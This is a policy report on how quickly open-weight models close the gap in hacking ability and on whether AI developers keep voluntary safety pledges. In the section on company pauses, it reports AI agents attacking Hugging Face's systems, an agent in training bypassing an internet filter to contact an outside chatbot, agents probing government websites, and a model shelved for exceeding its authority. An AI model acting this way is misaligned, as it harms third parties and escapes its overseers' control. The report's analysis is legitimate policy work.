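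Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune the models more for the public ones. Leading closed developers also don't always release their best models, and the index can't include a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, covers only hacking. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and others for a specialist with ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly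 seven months older.

The institute's published range of four to seven months comes from these comparisons. It understates how far V4-Pro is behind the frontier, because V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. But a full run of V4-Pro cost about $1.19 at list prices, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. More attempts help if the model fails by bad luck, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

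The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that UK AISI's internal tests found for most of 2025. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. The institute does not claim to know whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

Later results suggest that they had not done so by the autumn. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July, was significantly below the newest frontier models, both at writing exploits and on The Last Ones. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models on an index of cyber benchmarks. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so this lag puts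 it level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's methods differ from UK AISI's, so this figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

The lag also depends on which part of an attack the test covers. In November the Israeli firm A Security tested how well models find flaws planted in practice web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run, while the best of the five closed models found 86%. Each application had 14 flaws, so the difference is about one flaw per application. The test included no model from Anthropic.

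Finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security firm Semgrep, said in SC Media's July article *More Mythos-like models are coming* that Mythos's main achievement was turning suspected flaws into working attacks at scale, and that "Nothing open-weight is close to that." By late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This was easier than Mythos's task, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. But Firefox's developers had published the fixes before users received the update, so a criminal could have used the same method to attack people who could not yet protect themselves.

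The best open-weight models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup listed by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, needs at least 64 specialised chips, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla's report describes such a model as open but impossible for most people who have it to run. A well-funded criminal group can rent the chips, but a lone amateur would probably have to settle for a smaller, weaker model.

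In September, Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated that they lagged closed models by about 4.4 months overall. It used data from METR, a research non-profit that scores models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time. Mozilla calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about a year. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, which gives little support to that projection.

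### Why the followers catch up

A developer can learn a great deal from what others publish. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that a model trained to reason at length before answering could solve much harder problems. It kept most of the method to itself, but its rivals now knew that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and a paper explaining how the model was trained. Other developers could then start from DeepSeek's method.

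Reaching a given level of capability also takes less computing power over time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, scored 7 points higher on the index with about a sixth of that. In January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5's release, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 with perhaps a tenth of the computing power, although Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

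A follower may not even need to repeat the most expensive stage of development, which is training a base model on an enormous amount of text. Developers then improve the base model through post-training, for example by letting it practise tasks and rewarding success. Z.ai's model description on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model. Its scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled in about two months. Z.ai says the model's hacking ability grew faster than it expected, but the company must have expected some improvement, because it had trained the model on cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

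Some of the savings may come from distillation, and these estimates of training cost leave out what the original developer spent on the model being copied. In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House accused foreign developers of distilling American models without permission, but said the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer reliably true, and cited the cyber abilities of GLM-5.1. The Decoder hypothesizes that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails the American models on exploits. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of a model's ability came from distillation, which is unfortunate because distillation is one of the few causes of spread that American developers can act on.

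A single successful theft of a model like Mythos 5 could close the gap immediately, however long the average lag. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. That model was much less capable than today's, and no public evidence shows that a leading open-weight model of 2026 came from stolen weights.

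An agreement among frontier developers can make theft and distillation harder. It does very little to limit the spread of published methods, many of which come from companies outside the agreement, and nothing to stop training from getting cheaper.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why followers may not overtake the leading developers even if training keeps getting cheaper. Greater efficiency lets more developers afford a given level of performance (the "access effect"). It also gives every developer, including those with the most to spend, a better model for the same money (the "performance effect").

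Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year. A large company spends $800 million on its best model and a small one spends $100 million. The small company can match the large one's current model in three years, but by then the large company's $800 million buys a model that would cost $6.4 billion today. If neither changes its budget, both companies' models keep improving and the small company stays three years behind. If only the small company doubles its budget, it is two years behind.

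So dangerous abilities are likely to appear first at a few rich companies and reach everyone else later. This is the best argument for inviting so few developers to a summit, since they will probably see most new dangers first. The paper concludes that large developers should test for dangerous abilities and share what they find, and that governments should prepare for the abilities to become widely available or intervene to slow the spread of the most dangerous ones.

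Keeping a lead in AI protects people against only some dangers. A bank with the best model can look for flaws in its software before attackers with a weaker model find them. But if a model is good enough to help someone make a dangerous virus, it is just as useful to that person when a better model exists. To protect people, the better model would have to help produce a vaccine or detect the outbreak in time.

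### What a delay buys

Suppose that an American company's model can break into a common kind of hospital system, and that defenders start repairs on the day they learn of it. If they repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months, half are exposed after three months and a quarter after six. In general, the share still exposed is

(1/2)^(delay ÷ halving time),

where the halving time is how long defenders take to repair half of what remains. The table applies this to the two ends of UK AISI's range. The repair rates are invented.

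| Time to repair half of the remaining systems | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

The extra three months help most in the middle rows. When repairs are very fast, few systems are left to protect, and when they are very slow, three months makes little difference. Doubling the speed of repair has the same effect as doubling the delay. With a halving time of six months and a delay of four months, 63% of systems remain exposed. Governments could bring this down to 40% by delaying the spread of the ability another four months or by getting hospitals to repair their systems twice as fast.

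In practice, more systems usually remain exposed than the formula predicts. If defenders don't get access to the model until two months after the clock starts, a four-month delay gives them only two months to work, and 63% of systems remain exposed even at the three-month rate. Some systems may also never be repaired because their manufacturer has gone out of business. If 15% of systems are in this position, the exposed share at the three-month rate rises to 49% after four months and 32% after seven. Pre-deployment testing gives defenders more time than the formula assumes, because the published lags start only when a closed model is released.

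For biology, the time needed to halve the remaining preparation may be years, because governments have to build laboratories, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines. If it is three years, 87% of the work will still be undone after a seven-month delay. Governments therefore have reason to start at once and to want a much longer delay than any current lag provides.

### Restriction or resilience

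In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments should keep dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists and rogue states, much as they have tried to do with the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced AI chips, developers would guard their models' weights, and safeguards would stop hosted models from helping with weapons.

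Restrictions can be useful without being perfect. Most terrorist groups can't train a frontier model and would depend on someone else's. If restrictions stopped nine out of ten groups from getting help with a pathogen, they could save a great many lives even if the tenth still got help. Rivals can also share an interest in restriction. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

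The nuclear comparison is weakest on the resources required. A bomb needs about as much enriched uranium now as it did decades ago, but a model of a given ability needs less computing power every year. A government that tracks only the largest groups of chips today would eventually have to track much smaller ones to control the same ability. The 2026 company agreements don't cover chips, so they provide only part of what the strategy requires.

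Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, starts from falling costs in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She argues that keeping an ability scarce for long would require increasingly intrusive control over computing. But society can prepare during what she calls an "adaptation buffer", the period between a leading company's first demonstration of an ability and its wide availability. On this view, the most important thing officials learn from a government test is that they have limited time to prepare. If they find that a model can design attacks on water systems, they should assume that many people will be able to do so before long, and use the interval to protect those systems.

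Toner's approach still needs the leading companies to disclose what they find, and it works better if they don't publish the weights immediately. Project Glasswing fits it fairly well, since Anthropic withheld a model from the public so that selected defenders could use it to repair software. But an adaptation buffer can be too short. Four months may be enough for a browser maker, but probably not for a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years.

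Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical of restriction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that restriction requires cooperation from everyone able to build a capable model, so a single developer that doesn't cooperate can defeat it. They also argue that it leaves a few companies in control of powerful models, which reduces competition and creates single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means making society able to withstand and recover from misuse, whatever its source.

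They also think a model is often the wrong place to put the defence. A model asked to write a persuasive email to a company's staff can't distinguish a marketer from someone planning to steal passwords. An email filter can check who sent the message and where its links lead. It also works against emails written by humans, so an organisation that buys one benefits even if AI turns out less dangerous than people fear. The argument is weakest for dangers that no comparable filter can stop, such as a new virus. Societies can get better at detecting one, but the first people it infects will already have been harmed.

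Supporters of open models add that restrictions can leave defenders without the tools they need. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, safeguards stopped American frontier models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A hospital can also run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company, and nobody can withdraw the model later. UK AISI makes similar points, and adds that some safety research is possible only with access to the weights.

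Anthropic's head of international business, Guillaume Princen, says that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that Delangue's claim was overstated. He says hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. Some people on both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic earns its money from closed models and Hugging Face hosts open ones. The Hugging Face case is also less decisive than it looks, because a vetting scheme that had already approved the company for looser safeguards could have given it a better model than GLM-5.2.

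These people differ in their values, particularly over how much power a few companies should have. But much of their disagreement is about facts, and two factual questions matter most. One is how quickly defenders can fix vulnerable systems compared with how quickly the ability to attack them spreads. If hospitals fix half of their vulnerable systems each month, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restriction adds very little. If hospitals take a year, a longer delay alone won't protect them, but publishing the weights early leaves nearly all of them exposed.

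The other question is whether an agreement lengthens the delay. If followers depend heavily on distilling American models, vetted access and better detection could add several months. If they mostly use published methods and their own research, restrictions deprive defenders of a tool and hardly slow anyone else. An article in Lawfare cites the progress of open-weight models as evidence against restricting access. It points to an independent evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 was competitive on structured cyber tasks with closed models released shortly before it. But Kimi K2.5 was weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws in the same evaluation, so restriction may still have been delaying the spread of the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

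Better data could settle some of this. The operators of Gold Eagle could publish how long software makers take to repair the flaws reported to it, and how long users take to install the repairs. Developers that catch a distillation attempt could tell researchers roughly how many answers the customer had collected. Researchers have made several careful estimates of the lag in capability but none of comparable quality for the speed of repair, although the value of a delay depends equally on both.

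### The developers outside

An agreement to withhold an ability delays its spread only until the fastest outsider releases it. Suppose six companies agree to withhold an ability for a year, but one outsider would publish the weights of a model that has it after five months, and another would do so after seven. The agreement would then delay the spread by five months. Persuading only the slower outsider to join would add nothing, while persuading only the faster one would add two months. Summit hosts therefore have much more reason to recruit the fastest outsider than to increase the number of signatories.

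For hacking, the developers that matter most are Chinese, and none is known to have signed any of the 2026 texts. In August Z.ai nevertheless took precautions similar to those of American companies. It announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and it gave selected security partners access first. It then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once they were released.

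Two weeks gives defenders very little time to adapt. If they repair half of the remaining systems every three months, they repair about 10% in two weeks. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary precaution with OpenAI's and Anthropic's continuing restrictions on their most capable hacking models. Still, Z.ai set a precedent that others could extend. Its partners could use the two weeks to find flaws in widely used software. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 such flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, which runs much of the internet.

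Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights only 11 days after launching the model. UK AISI and CAISI still evaluated it, and according to The Decoder, its safeguards did not block exploit development or simulated attacks. But if testers ask a company outside the agreement to fix a weakness, they can't expect an answer before the weights are public.

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, warns in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that Chinese developers may also have much better models in private than the ones they have released. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months.

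Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish weights. In August, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, were Chinese open-weight models, by Mozilla's count. Open models earn little of the revenue there, since closed models took 96% of it between May and September 2025. But a company that can't match American models on quality, and whose customers may not trust a service hosted in China, has good reason to let those customers run the model themselves. By signing an agreement to withhold weights, Z.ai would give up much more than Anthropic, which has never published its own.

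American and European companies also publish weights. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI scores it about 9 points below GPT-5. Publishing a model that is well behind the frontier adds little danger if equally good open models already exist. Microsoft and Mistral both signed the Paris Call, and in July they and the data company Palantir signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. The two positions are consistent because the Call itself defends open-weight development. This suggests that an agreement to withhold weights would have to go far beyond the present texts.

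When there are several agreements, a company can sign only the one that would require it to change least. Meta, for example, accepted the White House Accord's auditors but not the Paris Call's commitments on publication and shutdown. The American framework for early government access covers only certain closed models so far, according to The Next Web. If that remains true, a developer could avoid government review by publishing its model's weights.

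### China's alternative

China is also competing for the support of governments that these agreements leave out. In Shanghai in July 2025, its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. Since then, 29 countries have agreed to found the organization. A year before Li's speech, the UN General Assembly had adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, so the idea had support well beyond China's closest partners.

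Many developing countries fear that controls on AI will slow their growth, much as developing countries at Canberra in 1989 feared that a chemical weapons ban would. The American approach, which invites "trusted partners" to ask for access, tends to aggravate this fear. China responds to it by offering governments capable models cheaply or for free, and can point to ones already available for download. A finance minister who remembers that Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days may well prefer a slightly worse model that stays on the ministry's own computers.

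The experts who met in July thought China's influence comes more from its open releases than from the organisation. If so, the releases will be hard to negotiate over. An American request to stop publishing open weights, if China treats them as foreign aid, is also a request to give up influence in Africa and Asia. Beijing would presumably want something in return, such as looser controls on chips.

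China has its own reasons to limit the most dangerous abilities. Its hospitals and banks use much of the same software as those elsewhere, and a criminal who downloads GLM-5.3 can attack a target in Chengdu as easily as one in Chicago. China's plans for talks with the United States on keeping AI away from non-state actors suggest that its officials recognise this. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports results that give them another reason for caution. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, and that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

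Free weights also give poorer countries less independence than the offer implies. A government that downloads Kimi K3 still needs dozens of advanced chips to run it for its hospitals and schools. American export controls may make those chips hard to buy, and most of these countries couldn't easily afford them anyway. Many would have to use a smaller model or rent computing power abroad, possibly from a Chinese company that could cut them off as quickly as an American one.

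## Do companies keep voluntary promises?

An agreement to hold back a dangerous ability delays its spread only if the companies that signed it keep their promises. Several groups of researchers have checked since 2023 whether companies do, and found that compliance varied widely between companies and between promises. On the public evidence, companies did worst on securing model weights, the promise most closely tied to limiting spread.

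### Scores for the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

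| Company | All 30 questions | Securing weights | Evidence of sharing non-public information with government |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | 33% | No |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% | No |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | No |
| Meta | 67% | 0% | No |
| Apple | 13% | 0% | No |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 17% | 2 of 16 |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. This doesn't show that membership makes a company keep its promises, because the Forum's members are also large developers with plenty of staff to write public documents, and the commitments fitted their business better. For example, a promise to guard unreleased weights barely applies to a company that mostly uses other companies' models.

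The three questions on securing weights covered storage, insider threats and staff access. Eleven companies got no points. The paper gives the average score as 17% in the abstract but 23% in the results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has no points in the text but 100% in a table of scores.

Some of the high marks mean less than they appear to. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them didn't make models that produce either. Other promises, including one to "protect children", were too vague to score with much confidence. The scores also can't show whether a promise changed what a company did. Every company reported what its models could do, for example, but companies usually advertise that anyway.

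### The Seoul frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a safety framework. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 11 of the 20 had done so by March, counting a draft from xAI. IBM and Samsung had published documents that covered only part of what they had promised, and seven had published nothing. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test to the 16 original signatories. Most of them, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025).

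By December 2025 METR had added only Nvidia, bringing its total to 12. The six companies that still had nothing were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. They included all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) had pointed out the month before. In July 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, to publish a full framework.

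Publishing a safety framework doesn't commit a company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices already found across the 12 frameworks would score 54%, so there is room to improve even if the criteria are too demanding for such a young industry. Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, so a company can comply without pausing.

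Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. About 75% of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document, although the companies added 173 new commitments. Where a company published an account of its revision, readers could clearly identify only 36% of the significant changes from it. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

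Google DeepMind, for example, changed its threshold for models that speed up AI research. An earlier version referred to research "substantially accelerating" from 2020–2024 rates and gave a doubling as an example. The next version dropped the doubling and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". The company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Zhu's figures warrant some caution because Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, under rules Zhu wrote, and no second person coded the documents independently. When other Claude models checked a sample, they found a similar share of weakened commitments, but their answers often differed on whether a company had announced a change clearly. The 75% figure is therefore more reliable than the 36% figure.

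For the July index, seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but the experts decided the grades. The grades reflect what the experts consider good practice, not only whether a company kept its promises. DeepSeek, for instance, failed even though it had not signed the Seoul commitments.

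### Disclosure and performance

Most of these scores depend on what companies choose to publish. Suppose 10 of the 16 White House signatories have a programme to detect insider threats, but only one describes it in public. Researchers who rely on public documents would report 6%, when the true figure is 63%. If a company describes a programme that it never properly set up, its score will be too high.

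Companies may have good reasons for silence. A detailed account of how a developer guards its weights could help someone steal them. Also, under the White House commitments, the companies promised public reports on only one of the eight subjects. But Wang and colleagues found at least one company that had published something on each of the questions about weights, so the others could probably say more without making theft easier.

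A company's conduct can differ widely from what its published documents suggest. Z.ai has no published framework, yet it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. xAI has published several versions of a framework, but according to the Future of Life Institute, it has no procedure connecting its risk thresholds to release decisions. A model could therefore exceed one of those thresholds without consequence.

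Someone has to look at a company's internal records to find out whether it follows its framework. An examiner could pick a recent model and ask for the test results, when managers saw them and what they decided. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends hiring outsiders for this, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had already promised to do so. The auditors required by the White House Accord could do similar work, but the public would learn the results only if the companies let the auditors publish them.

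### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy sorted models into levels of capability and set out the safeguards required at each. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The pledge did not depend on what other companies were doing.

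The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that pledge. It includes recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and a procedure for outside review. Its commitments about competitors are in an appendix. Under the new terms, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

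Anthropic gave two main reasons for narrowing its pledge. It said the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for when it made the pledge. It also argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

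A company that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful one, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. A promise that lapses when rivals are close also offers the least protection when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

Anthropic at least changed the pledge openly, before any publicly known case in which the pledge would have forced it to stop. Zhu found that the company explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments. However, readers could not clearly identify 58 of the revision's 86 significant changes from the company's account. One of those 58 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

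The change is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic also signed. They require a company to withhold a model whose risks remain above the company's threshold, with no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could still avoid contradicting them by setting its threshold high enough. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

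### Pauses that no summit required

Six weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and stopped some of their work.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning (the practice-and-reward training described earlier) of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

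The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a filter meant to restrict its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

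No summit text obliged either company to stop training after an incident. The Seoul promise comes closest, but it depends on a threshold that the company sets itself. The White House Accord, which OpenAI signed nine days after the September incident, doesn't mention pausing.

The pauses are good evidence that companies will sometimes give up time and sales for safety without a binding rule. But they came after things had gone wrong, while the pledge that Anthropic dropped would have required a company to stop before anyone was harmed. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful, because another attack on a stranger's network could have led to lawsuits or a government order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market in June.

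The pauses were also fairly short. OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the decision to OpenAI. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders know about the pauses mostly from the companies' own statements, so the difference between what companies disclose and what they do matters here too.

### Why releasing early can pay

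An example shows why a company might break a promise it would like everyone to keep. Two developers have each finished a model and promised to spend two more months on its safeguards. The table shows one developer's profit in made-up units.

| What the developer does | If its rival waits | If its rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 6 | 1 |
| Releases early | 10 | 4 |
| Releases early, with an expected penalty of 4 | 6 | 0 |

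Without a penalty, the developer and its rival face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by releasing early whatever the other does. The developer gains 10 instead of 6 if its rival waits, and 4 instead of 1 if its rival also releases early. Both therefore release early and gain 4 each, although each would have gained 6 if both had waited.

Now suppose that someone might catch and punish a developer that releases early. If *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the penalty, the expected penalty is *p* × *F*. Against a rival that waits, waiting is at least as good as releasing early if

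6 ≥ 10 − *pF*, which means that *pF* ≥ 4.

If the chance of detection is one in two, the penalty has to be at least 8. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty has to be at least 40. When a rival releases early, an expected penalty of 3 is enough, because the developer has less to gain by also releasing early. If the expected penalty is between 3 and 4, one developer will probably wait and the other won't.

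Because *p* and *F* are multiplied in this example, better monitoring won't change a developer's behaviour without a penalty, even if an auditor is certain to discover a broken promise. None of the summit texts sets a penalty.

Real companies can lose money even without a formal penalty. Banks and hospitals may avoid a developer with a reputation for recklessness, employees may leave, and people harmed by the unfinished model may sue. Any of these adds to *F*. In the example, a developer that waits alone gets the worst result, so these risks probably help explain why OpenAI stopped training when no agreement required it to.

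The example also covers only one round. The same companies release new models every few months, and each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose both keep waiting until one releases early, after which neither waits again. The company that releases early gains 4 once, by getting 10 instead of 6, but loses 2 in every later round, when it gets 4 instead of 6. If it expects at least two more rounds, it does no better by breaking the promise.

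That calculation works only if each company can tell what the others have done. Companies can see a rival's release date more easily than the quality of its safeguards, so a developer could wait the full two months but spend them making its product faster. Cooperation is also harder to maintain among six companies than between two, because a company that retaliates against one cheat by releasing early also hurts the four that waited. The table counts only the companies' profits, although most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

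### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation without penalties on a much larger scale. In October 1989, a month after the Canberra conference, the Chemical Manufacturers Association started a programme called Responsible Care. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

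In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, had reduced their pollution faster than other chemical firms. US law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, so King and Lenox had ten years of figures for 3,606 factories and about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

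Members polluted more than similar firms when the programme began, and they did not improve faster afterwards. In the simplest comparison they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis of whether firms changed after joining or leaving. Few firms joined or left during the period, so the stricter analysis had little data. The researchers therefore claim only cautiously that the programme harmed its members' performance, but they found no sign that it helped.

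The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same period. Non-members did at least as well as members, so the fall does not prove that self-regulation worked. Claims about voluntary AI commitments need a similar comparison between signatories and non-signatories, because a company that improves its safeguards after signing might have done so anyway.

The study covers only one programme and one kind of pollution, and members may have looked worse because they reported their emissions more carefully. In 2002 an industry representative told Duke University's student newspaper that the programme had since replaced its earlier codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). King has since argued that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of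 regulation, and often on outside checks (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

The Seoul frameworks resemble the early version of Responsible Care, since each company sets its own thresholds and mostly judges for itself whether it has met them. But nobody could yet repeat the chemical study for AI, because developers don't have to publish a standard measure comparable to a factory's emissions. King and Lenox warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries.

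They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. A government regulator backed the association. Twice the association showed the regulator its assessment of a member, and the regulator carried out its own inspection. In one case, the regulator ordered the plant to shut down. The auditors that AI companies are hiring under the White House Accord will report to a committee of each company's own board.

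## Should the promises become binding?

A regulator backed the nuclear industry's inspectors, but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that no federal agency has the job of supervising companies under the White House Accord. In 2026 politicians and executives proposed four ways of making AI developers keep their promises. Some would let the companies police themselves under public promises, and others want national laws. Macron would make access to markets depend on agreed principles. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants a shared international framework.

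### Self-policing or national law

President Trump praised the Accord for its "tremendous self-policing aspect". His administration also opposes state laws on how companies develop AI. In March 2026 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, complained of a "growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes", according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg signed the Accord for Meta, which had refused the EU's code of practice the year before. So far, then, Meta has preferred promises that no regulator enforces.

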